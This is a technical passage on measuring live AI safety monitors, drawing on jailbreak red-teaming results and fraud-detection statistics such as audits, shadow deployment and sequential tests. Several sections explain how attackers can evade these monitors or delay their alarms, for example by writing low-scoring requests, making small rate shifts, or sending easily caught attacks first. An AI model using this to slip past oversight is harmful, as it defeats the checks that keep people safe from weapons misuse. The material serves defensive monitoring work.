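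Bounty rules can bias the estimate in the other direction. Many bounties pay only the first person to report a weakness, so people who find it later have little reason to report it. Weaknesses that several people found then appear in the records only once, which raises f₁ and makes the unexplored part look larger than it is. Developers who use the formula should ask for duplicate reports, perhaps offering a small payment for them, and record them.

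### Effort at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute has used its own experts to test safeguards from several companies. In December 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using an attack that was already public. In the later one they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The institute describes this as a 40-fold increase in effort. It also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

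The 40-fold figure compares one break of each system. Even if breaks occurred at a constant rate, a single break could easily come much earlier or several times later than average, so the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to more than 1,500. The failure of public attacks on the later system is better evidence of improvement than the ratio, because it doesn't depend on how lucky the experts were.

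The increase doesn't apply to AI systems in general. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes one model that the team he leads at the institute broke in about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took 30 minutes and others five hours. Davies calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric". He expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, so what an expert can do in an hour will also change. If his team became more skilled during those six months, the later system was harder to break than the ratio suggests.

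In a newer result from May 2026, the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This test and the earlier seven-hour one covered different kinds of misuse, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards have weakened.

Automation makes expert hours harder to compare. The team used its own algorithm to send thousands of prompts to another system. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, an expert may need only a few hours to set it up, after which it generates the jailbreaks automatically.

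Suppose an expert spends two hours preparing an automated search, which then runs for a day and breaks a monitor after 100,000 queries. Anthropic's red-teamers sent the production system about 114 queries per hour of work. At that rate, sending 100,000 would take one person almost 900 hours. A developer could report the automated break as taking two expert hours, 26 hours of elapsed time or 100,000 queries. If it reported only expert hours, the monitor would look much weaker than it did before automation, even if the number of queries needed had stayed the same.

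The number of queries matters because each one gives the developer a chance to notice the attack and close the account. Money is a better measure for attackers who can open many accounts and run searches in parallel, although the cost of a given search will fall as models get cheaper. If a developer reports expert hours, elapsed time, queries and spending, readers can judge which would limit the attackers they are worried about. The developer also needs to describe the tools the red-teamers used, since an attack that took 30 hours by hand may take less time with an automated search.

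## How can a live monitor be measured when it blocks what it needs to observe?

Only live traffic contains real attackers, but a live monitor affects which of their attacks the developer discovers. If the monitor flags a request, a reviewer may check it. If it lets an attack pass, the developer may hear about it weeks later or never. If it blocks a request, nobody sees what the request would have led to. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decisions being evaluated also determine which cases get labeled.

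The resulting bias can make a monitor look better or worse than it is. If a bank's investigators check only flagged payments, and the bank counts only the frauds they confirm, its monitor will appear to catch 100% of fraud. A shop that blocks every flagged payment and counts only the frauds its customers report will measure a catch rate of 0%, because every reported fraud is one the monitor let through.

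### What fraud investigators see

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a typical card-fraud system, modelled on their industrial partner's. Fixed rules refuse the most obvious frauds. A classifier then scores the remaining payments, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the riskiest ones. Their findings arrive quickly but cover few payments. For the rest, the company waits for customers to dispute a charge. After a set period, such as a month, it treats every undisputed payment as genuine.

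If both the classifier and the cardholder miss a fraud, the company records it as a legitimate payment, and the next classifier learns from it as an example of normal spending.

Investigators see only a small part of card fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) used data with about 200,000 card transactions a day. Roughly 0.2% of these, or about 400 a day, were fraudulent, and the investigators had time for only 100 checks. Even if every check had found a fraud, they would have seen only about a quarter of the total.

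In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that companies should keep feedback and delayed labels separate. Feedback is recent but covers only the payments the classifier flagged. If half of its alerts are correct, half of the feedback is fraud, compared with less than 1% of all payments. Delayed labels cover every payment but may be out of date when they arrive. The researchers trained one classifier on each kind of label and averaged the two scores. This gave substantially more precise alerts than training on all the labels together, where the few recent cases had little influence.

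Separating feedback from delayed labels also helps with measurement. Feedback shows what share of alerts are correct but gives little information about misses. Investigators who confirm a fraud usually check the card's other recent payments, which uncovers some misses, but only on cards the classifier had already flagged. Delayed labels are better for estimating the detection rate, although they reflect last month's attackers and leave out any fraud that customers didn't notice.

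Selective labels can also look like adaptation by attackers. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, describes a model trained on payments from 2013 that blocked every payment with a score above 50. A year later, the same kind of model trained on 2014's payments performed much worse. The old model had been blocking the frauds it recognised, so their outcomes were missing from the new model's training data. Manapat says that fraudsters do change their methods, but that this wasn't the reason for such a large drop.

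### Delay, censoring and random audits

A label can be missing because it hasn't arrived yet or because nobody will ever supply it. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, represent this with two factors, each equal to 0 or 1:

label available = (enough time has passed) × (someone supplies a label)

Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, had already classified data by whether labels arrive immediately or late, and whether all cases or only some receive them. They assumed that the classifier doesn't influence which labels arrive. A safety monitor often does influence this, so Prati and de Faria distinguish between censoring, where a case's chance of getting a label depends on the monitor's decision, and random auditing, where every case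 has the same chance.

Delay makes an estimate out of date but doesn't otherwise bias it, provided that catches and misses take equally long to confirm. A random audit gives an unbiased estimate from fewer cases. Censoring, which leaves some cases without a label, biases the estimate, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. A developer can correct for censoring by also checking a random share of the cases that would otherwise get no label. Prati and de Faria point out that if none of those cases are checked, there is no way to validate a correction for them.

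Random audits take a long time to find rare attacks. If attacks are a share p of traffic and reviewers check a random share b, the chance that W requests contain no verified attack is

(1 − pb)^W

In the running example, ten of each week's 100,000 requests are attacks. If reviewers check 1% of the traffic, or 1,000 requests a week, the chance that they find no attacks is 37% after ten weeks and 5% after 30. If the monitor misses one attack in ten, reviewers need 300 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack.

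The wait is longer when attacks come in bursts. Prati and de Faria simulated a rare class that made up about 8% of cases but arrived in clusters. The formula predicts that under 1% of 60-case windows would contain none of that class, but in the simulation 58% contained none.

A detection rate calculated from a window with no confirmed attacks is zero divided by zero. Monitoring software often replaces this with 0 or 1, so a dashboard might show that the monitor caught nothing or everything. Prati and de Faria recommend giving no value instead. When an estimate relies partly on guesses about unlabelled cases, they also report what share of it comes from verified cases.

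### Auditing what the monitor let through

Reviewers can find more missed attacks per hour if they concentrate on suspicious requests. The developer can still estimate the total number of missed attacks if it knows the probability that each request was selected for review. It does this by inverse-probability weighting, in which a missed attack that had a one-in-five chance of being reviewed counts as five. The estimate is right on average because a missed attack with selection probability π adds 1/π to the total in a share π of samples and nothing in the rest, which averages to one.

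Suppose a large service has 100 attacks a day. The monitor catches 90 and misses 10, which are among a million unflagged requests. Eight of the missed attacks are in the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests, and the other two are in the remaining 995,000. Reviewers check 1,000 random requests from each group every day.

| Group | Requests a day | Missed attacks a day | Found a day, on average | Each one found counts as |
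|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 5,000 | 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Low-scoring | 995,000 | 2 | 0.002 | 995 |

The true detection rate is 90% throughout, with ten misses a day. The average estimate is correct, since 1.6 × 5 plus 0.002 × 995 is about ten. But reviewers find a low-scoring attack only about once every 500 days. In 94% of 30-day months they find none, and the estimate is about eight misses a day, which implies a detection rate of 92%. In nearly all the other months they find one. Its weight of 995, spread over 30 days, raises the estimate to about 41 misses a day and lowers the estimated detection rate to 69%.

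Dividing the 2,000 checks differently doesn't help much. With an equal split, the standard error of one day's estimate is about 45 attacks. The best possible split reduces it to 36 by assigning almost 90% of the checks to the low-scoring group, but more than doubles the error in the count of high-scoring misses.

A month without finding any low-scoring attacks is weak evidence that there are few of them. If 30,000 checks find no attacks, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one attack in 10,000 requests. In a group of 995,000 requests a day, that allows about 100 missed attacks a day, more than the monitor catches.

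Now suppose the people behind the eight high-scoring attacks learn to write requests with lower scores. The monitor still misses ten attacks a day, but all of them are now in the low-scoring group, where reviewers will find one about every 100 days. There is a 74% chance that reviewers find none in the next month. If they find none, the estimated detection rate rises from about 92% to 100%, and the developer may think the monitor has improved. Attackers can cause this without knowing about the audit, because a request that scores well below the threshold is also less likely to be blocked.

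A developer can make this harder by using information that attackers can't test to choose the groups. For example, it could run a second classifier whose score only determines which requests reviewers check. Attackers can learn about the first monitor from what it blocks, but they get no such feedback from the second classifier. If the second classifier put eight of the ten missed attacks into a group of 5,000, reviewers would again find 1.6 a day. This advantage may shrink once the developer starts closing accounts based on the audit's findings.

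Fraud-detection companies have been reluctant to spend investigators' time on random checks. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues ruled out checking large numbers of possibly uninteresting payments because they did not think it would be acceptable. Carcillo and colleagues tested assigning five of the 100 daily checks to random transactions, and the system detected fraud less accurately than when all 100 went to the riskiest ones. Five random checks a day would also have been too few to measure how much fraud the system missed, because they would have found only about 0.6 frauds over the 60 days of data.

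Labeling 1,000 random unchecked transactions a day as genuine, without investigating them, worked best for training and improved the precision of the top 100 alerts by about 6%. Nearly all the labels were correct because fraud is rare. But a company couldn't use them to measure its detection rate, because any missed fraud among those transactions would be labeled genuine.

Random sampling is also better at detecting changes far from the cases a system normally selects for checking, according to earlier work cited by Carcillo and colleagues. Attackers cause this kind of change when they learn to score low. A short trial may not show this advantage.

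### Letting some blocked payments through

Auditing unflagged traffic shows how many attacks the monitor missed. To calculate a detection rate, the developer also needs to know how many of the blocked requests were attacks. A payments company can estimate this by letting through a random sample of the payments it would have blocked and checking whether customers later dispute them.

Manapat illustrates the method with invented figures. A company processes a million payments, and its model scores 100,000 of them above the blocking threshold. The company releases a random 5% of these, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. The model's precision is therefore about 80%. Each released payment stands for 20, so the company estimates that 80,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments were fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold and went through. The estimated detection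 rate is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

Releasing fraud costs money, and a company learns little from releasing a payment that is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends lowering the release rate as the score rises. The company might release a fairly large share of payments just above the threshold, but only one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 of those with the highest scores. It then weights each released payment by the inverse of its release probability.

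The company can also use the same data to evaluate thresholds it has never tried. In another of Manapat's examples, four payments went through. Two had scores below 50 and weights of 1, and one of these was fraudulent. The other two scored above 50 and went through only because of the random release. One was legitimate, with a weight of 4, and the other was fraudulent, with a weight of 5. With a threshold of 50, the model's precision is 5/9, or 56%, and its detection rate is 5/6, or 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 would allow the legitimate payment with a weight of 4 and still block the fraudulent one with a weight of 5, so precision would rise to 100% and the detection rate would stay at 83%. A company can compare any number of new models in the same way without deploying each one.

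Large weights can make the results unstable. Stripe first tracked its model's performance over a rolling 90-day window, and the figures occasionally jumped sharply. Manapat traced the jumps to single payments with very high scores. If the company releases one such payment in 10,000, the released payment gets a weight of 10,000, and the estimate jumps when that payment enters the window and again when it leaves.

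Manapat suggests calculating error bars with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed cases, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies between them. This works well with millions of payments, but it can mislead a developer who has observed very few attacks. In the audit example, if reviewers found no low-scoring attacks, the new samples would not contain any either, so the error bars would leave out the largest source of uncertainty.

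The calculation also assumes that payments are independent, but fraudsters whose payment is declined often try again. At a 5% release rate, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through if the company makes a new random choice each time. Manapat recommends making one choice for all attempts in a checkout session. A fraudster could still start new sessions, which a company could counter by deciding once for each card or account.

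### When a blocked request is too dangerous to release

Random release is reasonable when the company can afford the losses. Manapat imagines a risk team that deliberately lets through $10,000 of fraud a month. A developer can't set a budget like this for help with biological weapons, because a single useful answer could contribute to many deaths and nobody can take it back. If the monitor in the running example blocked nine such requests a week, releasing 5% would give an attacker an answer about every two weeks.

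The developer can still have reviewers read blocked requests and judge whether they were attacks. It can also audit unflagged traffic without adding risk, since those requests have already gone through. But blocking prevents it from seeing how the model would have answered and what the user would have done next.

The developer can run the blocked request through the guarded model in a closed system and grade the answer without sending it to the user. This separates the attacks that would have worked from those the model would have refused anyway. But it shows only one step of the conversation, and an attacker who got a partial answer might have asked for the rest.

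To see what a flagged user does next, the developer could reply with a weaker model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. The user's follow-up questions may help a reviewer tell a student from someone planning an attack. But Jain and colleagues found that attacks designed for one model often fail against another, so the user may act differently than they would have with the original model. Attackers may also notice the worse answers and conclude that the monitor flagged them. Legitimate users flagged by mistake would get worse answers too, perhaps without knowing why.

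A company could release only the blocked cases with little at stake, such as payments under $20. That would give a good estimate for small payments but none for large ones, because no large payments would be released. If fraudsters who steal large amounts use different methods, the company would have no basis for applying the estimate to them.

### A month in shadow

Shadow deployment avoids some of these problems because the new monitor doesn't block anything. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the version that Sharma and colleagues had described earlier. The trial also showed how much computing the monitor would need, since the first stage, which uses less compute, passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second.

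Live traffic can also reveal differences between monitors that do not show up in stored data. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their earlier systems to flag 0.1% of the stored conversations in WildChat. On production traffic, one flagged 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%, so the first refused queries almost twice as often as the second.

A new monitor in shadow mode flags requests without blocking them, so the developer can see the answers and the users' next steps for the requests it would have blocked. This is safe only if an existing monitor continues to stop dangerous requests, so the outcomes cover only attacks that get past the existing monitor. If both monitors recognise the same obvious attacks, the new monitor will have a lower detection rate in the trial than it would have alone.

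Shadow deployment can't show how attackers will react to a new monitor, because they get no signal from it. Suppose the monitor in the running example spends four weeks in shadow mode and flags 36 of 40 confirmed attacks. The 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 76% to 97%. That interval applies to attackers who may have adapted to the existing safeguards but not to the new monitor. Once the monitor starts blocking requests, they have a reason to change their methods.

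The false positive rate is less likely to change after launch, though it can. Legitimate users who are refused may rephrase the question and trigger the monitor again, and they had no reason to rephrase during the trial.

A developer can estimate how much attackers adapted by comparing detection rates before and after launch. The developer has to audit both periods the same way, and other causes of drift can contribute to the difference. In the running example, the four weeks before launch and the four weeks after would each provide about 40 attacks. If the detection rate started at 90%, it would have to fall to about 65% for the developer to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

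### Signals that need no labels

Companies that can't wait for labels often track other signals. Solozobov sorts those used in fraud detection and lending into seven kinds, each with its own weakness.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of risk scores | A change in how many cases look risky | Scores can stay the same while the monitor gets worse |
| Distribution of input features | A new mix of customers or payments | Many such changes are harmless |
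| The model's confidence | Cases the model is unsure about | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between models | Changes that affect the models differently | Every model may fail in the same way |
| Rejection rates and review workload | Sudden changes in operations | Gradual change within the normal range |
| Early outcomes | Trouble before the final labels arrive | No information until the first outcomes come in |
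| Labels predicted by another model | An estimate of the error rate | The other model may drift too |

The Population Stability Index is a common way to measure changes in scores or features. It divides cases into bands and compares each band's current share, a, with its share in a reference period, r:

PSI = Σ (a − r) ln(a/r)

Financial companies commonly treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as a significant change. That threshold is far too high to detect a change in rare attacks. Suppose the monitor in the running example flags all ten attacks and 50 legitimate requests each week. If attackers then find a method that always gets through, the detection rate falls from 100% to zero, but the number of flags falls only from 60 to 50. With one band for flagged requests and one for the rest, the PSI is about 0.00002, a ten-thousandth of the usual threshold. Watching the number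 of flags wouldn't help much either, because it often changes by ten through chance alone.

Label-free signals can also raise alarms when nothing is wrong. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test detected a change in the data, but none of the changes mattered in practice. In his own experiment on 11 years of loan data, ordinary changes drove his combined warning score to its maximum in the later periods. The underlying measurements were more informative than the combined score because they still distinguished ordinary change from the faults he had added to the features.

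Some methods estimate the detection rate from the monitor's own scores. If the scores are accurate probabilities, their sum over the unflagged requests is the expected number of misses. Prati and de Faria use such probabilities in place of labels that haven't arrived, and replace each one when the real label comes in. The error in their estimate depends on how accurate the probabilities are. If labels take longer to arrive than the window lasts, the estimate is based entirely on the model's own predictions.

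Solozobov warns that these estimates tend to become too optimistic when the relation between the data and the right answer changes. In the running example, suppose the monitor flags 59 requests in a week, with probabilities that add up to nine attacks. The probabilities of the unflagged requests add up to one, so the estimated detection rate is 90%. Attackers then find a wording to which the monitor assigns a probability of one in 100,000, and all ten of the next week's attacks use it. Together they add only 0.0001 to the expected number of misses, which stays at about one. The monitor still flags 50 legitimate requests, and if their probabilities are typical of flagged requests, they add up to about 7.6 attacks. The estimated detection rate is then about 88%, although the monitor caught none of the ten attacks.

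## Can sequential tests give valid answers while attackers respond?

Confirmed attacks arrive a few at a time, and a worried developer will check the monitor's record after every batch. Ordinary statistical tests don't account for repeated checks. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it on new data, so a developer who tests each week's attacks separately for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵²), even if the monitor never gets worse.

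Pooling all the attacks so far reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. For a standard two-sided test with plenty of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten evenly spaced checks and 32% after fifty. It approaches 100% if the checks never stop, because random variation can produce a significant result at each one.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated coin tosses and computed an ordinary lower bound on the share of heads, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong in 10% of runs when they checked it once per run. When they recomputed it as the tosses came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

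One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks, but this makes each check much weaker. When Podkopaev and Ramdas halved the permitted error at every check, the bounds stopped getting tighter even as data accumulated. Reducing it more slowly gave tighter bounds, but they were still looser than those from a method designed for continuous checking.

### Multiplying the evidence

The classical method for continuous checking is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares two explanations of the data after every observation and stops when the evidence clearly favours either one. A developer who only wants an alarm can keep the test running until the evidence favours the explanation that warrants one.

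In the running example, suppose the developer tolerates a miss rate of 2% and fears one of 10%. After each confirmed attack, it divides the probability of the outcome at the feared rate by the probability at the tolerated rate. A miss gives 0.10/0.02 = 5, and a catch gives 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. The evidence that the monitor has become worse starts at 1 and is the product of these ratios:

evidence = 5^(misses) × 0.918^(catches)

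The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20. This happens if the monitor misses two of the first four attacks, three of the first 24, four of the first 44 or five of the first 64.

The threshold of 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the test runs. If the true miss rate is 2%, the average ratio is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × (0.90/0.98) = 1. The evidence then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. If the gambler stops on reaching $20, the average final amount can't exceed $1, so at most one gambler in 20 can ever reach $20. This is Ville's inequality, which applies to any quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and isn't expected to rise.

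Statisticians call a running measure of evidence like this an e-process. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines it as having an average value of at most 1 if the claim being tested is true, whatever rule someone uses to decide when to stop. The developer can therefore check the evidence after every attack, stop early or continue longer than planned.

We can use the logarithm of the evidence to estimate how soon a true alarm would come. Each miss adds 1.609 to it and each catch subtracts 0.085. If the true miss rate is 10%, each attack adds 0.1 × 1.609 − 0.9 × 0.085 = 0.084 on average. The logarithm must reach ln 20, or about 3.0, to trigger the alarm, which takes roughly 36 confirmed attacks, or about 3.6 weeks.

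The actual average is about 43 attacks, because the last miss usually pushes the evidence well past 20 and the formula leaves out this overshoot. Half of all alarms come within 33 attacks, but about one in eight takes more than eight weeks. These figures exclude the time needed to confirm each attack.

The test can easily fail to detect smaller increases in the miss rate. With these ratios, the evidence tends to grow only if the true miss rate is above about 5%. At 4%, twice the tolerated rate, it tends to shrink, and the alarm may never sound. The developer could run a second test with a feared rate of 4% and average the two measures of evidence, since an average of e-processes is also an e-process. The evidence from either test would then have to reach 40 to trigger the alarm on its own. The higher threshold adds about eight attacks to the estimate for a miss rate of 10%.

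The 5% guarantee is exact here because the developer chose both miss rates instead of estimating them. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar alarm that follows a language model's output step by step. There, a classifier trained on earlier outputs estimates the likelihood ratio, so the guarantee holds only with high probability over the choice of training data.

### When attackers choose the next attack

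The argument about fair bets doesn't require the attacks to be independent or to come from a fixed mix. Let mₙ be the chance that the monitor misses the nth attack, given everything that happened before it. Suppose this chance never exceeds 2%, whatever attackers learn and however they respond. Two lines then prove that the guarantee still holds:

1. The expected evidence after attack n is the current evidence × [5mₙ + (0.90/0.98)(1 − mₙ)], which is at most the current evidence, because the bracket equals 1 at mₙ = 2% and is smaller below that.
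2. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses the same kind of proof for a system whose errors can be observed only in the answers it releases. The system's choice of which answers to release doesn't invalidate the test, as long as it makes each choice before the result is known. Reviewers auditing a monitor can also choose what to examine next based on what they have already found, using the tests developed in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026).

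The condition on mₙ is stricter than an overall miss rate of 2%. Suppose every attack arrives as two identical copies, and the monitor misses both copies of 2% of the attacks. Once it misses the first copy, it will certainly miss the second, so mₙ is 100% for the second copy. The chance of an alarm within the first 44 attempts is nearly 10%, although the overall miss rate is still the 2% that the developer tolerates. Counting each pair as one attack restores the guarantee.

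The developer also has to record attacks whether or not the monitor caught them. If a shop hears only about the frauds its monitor missed, two reports would trigger the alarm (5 × 5 = 25), even if the monitor was excellent.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so attackers can still delay a true one. If they send 100 attacks that the monitor easily catches, the evidence falls to about 0.0002. If the miss rate then rises to 10%, the alarm takes about 137 attacks to trigger instead of 36. Ten weeks of genuinely good performance would have the same effect. Attackers who send nothing during a test leave no evidence either way.

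### Average risk so far and risk next week

Developers often want an estimate of the miss rate as well as an alarm. A confidence sequence gives an interval at each check, and all the intervals contain the true value with a stated probability. To build one, the developer tests every possible miss rate at once and keeps those that the tests haven't rejected.

If attackers change their methods, there may be no single true miss rate. The interval can instead cover the average of m₁, m₂ and so on up to the latest attack. In the running example, the following upper bound holds at every check with at least 95% probability:

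average miss rate so far ≤ (5.4 + 1.45 × misses) / attacks

The proof again uses a quantity that isn't expected to rise. Each attack multiplies it by e^(0.55mₙ), and a miss also multiplies it by e^(−0.8). The average multiplier is at most 1, so Ville's inequality gives a 95% chance that the product stays below 20 forever. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound. The developer must choose the constant 0.8 in advance, and other values would give better bounds for other numbers of misses.

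| Attacks | Misses | 95% upper bound for a single check | 95% upper bound for every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 7.2% | 13.6% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 6 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% | 3.4% |

A bound that can be checked continuously is much less precise at first than one that can be checked only once, but the gap is much smaller later. The single-check bound also assumes that attacks are independent and the miss rate is constant, while the continuous bound allows attackers to respond to everything that has happened so far.

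A confidence sequence gets this protection by bounding only the average risk so far. Suppose a monitor has missed 20 of 1,000 attacks when attackers discover a method that gets through 60% of the time. A week later, it has missed 26 of 1,010, and the upper bound on the average has risen to 4.3%. That bound can be correct even though the monitor now misses most attacks. To say anything about next week, the developer has to assume something about how much attackers can change before then.

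The same limitation applies when attacks are nearly identical. If a monitor catches a long campaign of copies, its average miss rate falls, but the low average is little evidence of how well the monitor will do against the next campaign.

Podkopaev and Ramdas call the average so far the "running risk" and use it to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Their method computes an upper bound on a model's error rate in stored data and a lower bound on its running error rate in live data. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The method allows the data to drift but assumes that cases are independent, so a developer facing attackers who respond would need bounds like the one above.

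One experiment gave altered images to a model that had learned to read handwritten digits, with the alarm set to detect a ten-point rise in errors. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them didn't consistently trigger the alarm, but shifting them did, even though a shift looks the most harmless to a person. A system that raised an alarm about any change in the images would have treated all three alterations alike. Telling them apart required correct labels for the live images, although the labels could arrive late and in batches.

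### Changes that begin at an unknown time

A test that starts on the day of deployment is slow to notice later changes, because months of good results push the evidence far below 1. The CUSUM procedure (short for "cumulative sum") solves this by never letting old successes count against a new alarm. After each attack, it calculates

evidence = ratio for this attack × max(previous evidence, 1)

where the ratio is still 5 for a miss and 0.918 for a catch. The 100 easily caught attacks in the earlier example would no longer delay anything. A close relative, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, replaces max(previous evidence, 1) with previous evidence + 1. This adds up the evidence for a change at every possible starting point.

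The Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM procedures both give the monitor a new chance to fail the test after every attack, so a false alarm will eventually happen. The developer therefore controls how often false alarms occur. Shin and colleagues prove that an alarm threshold of A gives an average of at least A observations before a false alarm. This is because the Shiryaev–Roberts evidence rises by at most one per observation on average when nothing has changed. The CUSUM evidence is never larger, so it can't reach the threshold sooner. The result holds even if an adversary uses the data so far to decide when and how to change, but Shin and colleagues' limits on the delay before a true alarm need further assumptions.

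A threshold of 20 guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 20 attacks, or two weeks, apart on average. A developer who wants an average of at least 1,000 attacks, or nearly two years, can set the threshold at 1,000. Detecting a rise in the miss rate to 10% would then take about 82 attacks, by the same logarithmic formula.

That threshold is much higher than necessary if attacks are independent and the miss rate stays at exactly 2% until the change. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an approximation that suggests a CUSUM threshold of about 56 would be enough here. With that threshold, the logarithmic formula gives a delay of about 48 attacks instead of 82. In this example, a guarantee that holds however attackers respond therefore makes the delay about 70% longer.

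A test can also cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as the test with a fixed starting point does. Shin and colleagues note that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, because each new starting point gets a smaller share of the permitted error. A developer who expects to run a monitor for years may prefer an occasional false alarm to an increasingly slow test.

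Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applies the two approaches to Freddie Mac mortgages. A model predicted which borrowers would repay early, and Xu tested how strongly its scores were related to the outcomes. The test took the number of early repayments each month as given, so a wave of refinancing wouldn't trigger an alarm by itself. For a model not retrained since 2015, a test started in January 2016 with a threshold of 20 never signalled that the relation had fallen below a tolerated minimum. A second rule, which compared confidence sequences started in different months, signalled a weakening in April 2018. The results are compatible, since the relation can weaken without falling below the minimum. The second rule guaranteed an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm.

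### Why small shifts take so long to find

The expected delay is roughly the logarithm of the alarm threshold divided by the average evidence per attack. That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new miss rate, q, and the old one, p:

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For a small shift s, D is about s²/(2p(1 − p)). The delay therefore grows as the inverse square of the shift, so halving the shift makes the delay about four times as long. A smaller shift produces fewer extra misses, and each one is weaker evidence because the two explanations predict nearly the same results.

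The table shows the delay after a change from a miss rate of 2%. Each test has an alarm threshold of 20, starts at the moment of the change and uses the new rate as its feared rate. The figures leave out overshoot.

| New miss rate | Attacks before the alarm | Weeks | Extra attacks missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 6% | 112 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 4% | 378 | 38 | 7.6 |
| 3% | 1,352 | 135 | 13.5 |

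If attackers switch methods every four weeks, only the largest of these shifts is likely to trigger an alarm before the next switch. Attackers who make smaller shifts can also get more extra attacks through in total (last column), because the delay before an alarm grows faster than the shift shrinks.

For a given average time between false alarms, no test has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM, provided the developer knows the old and new rates and the observations are independent. But Ramtin and colleagues point out that the usual formula for this delay assumes attackers don't adapt to the alarm. They study an attacker who knows how often the developer accepts false alarms and uses this to choose how much to shift the rate. A small enough shift can make the delay about as long as the time between false alarms, which makes the alarm nearly useless.

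For normally distributed measurements, this happens when the shift is proportional to 1/√γ, where γ is the required average time between false alarms. In the running example, if γ is 1,000 attacks, a similar calculation gives a shift of roughly half a percentage point. An attacker who stayed within that limit would gain about five extra successes per 1,000 attacks. This may be tolerable for card fraud, but probably not for requests where a single success could help someone make a weapon.

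### Alarms based on a classifier's scores

All these tests need confirmed attacks. But a monitor also scores every request, so a developer could apply similar methods to the scores without waiting for confirmation. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts, including Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma.

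Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set from the beginning of the stream. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The experiment covered four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window sizes, with 20 random repetitions of each combination, for a total of 800 runs.

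The detector succeeded in 694 of these, or 86.8%. To count as a success, it had to raise the alarm after the change began and stay silent on a separate stream with no change. Every stream with a change eventually triggered an alarm, so all the failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The delay also varied by classifier, averaging 28 prompts with one and 86 with another for paraphrased requests.

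Leong also tested one of the classifiers on a more varied mix of harmless traffic, which combined ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, but resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the traffic reduced it to 2.6%. The main detector has no anytime-valid guarantee. Leong set its thresholds by simulating streams of limited length, and the chance of a false alarm would be higher over a longer period.

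The detection results show that the scores changed, not that the classifier became less accurate. Most of the later prompts were harmful and the earlier ones weren't, so a classifier that worked perfectly would also have produced a large change. An attack that fools the classifier can produce a much smaller change. In a separate test, Leong used 22 harmful prompts that had been altered until one classifier scored them as safe. The detector missed them in 38 of 40 runs on that classifier, because most of their scores resembled those of harmless prompts.

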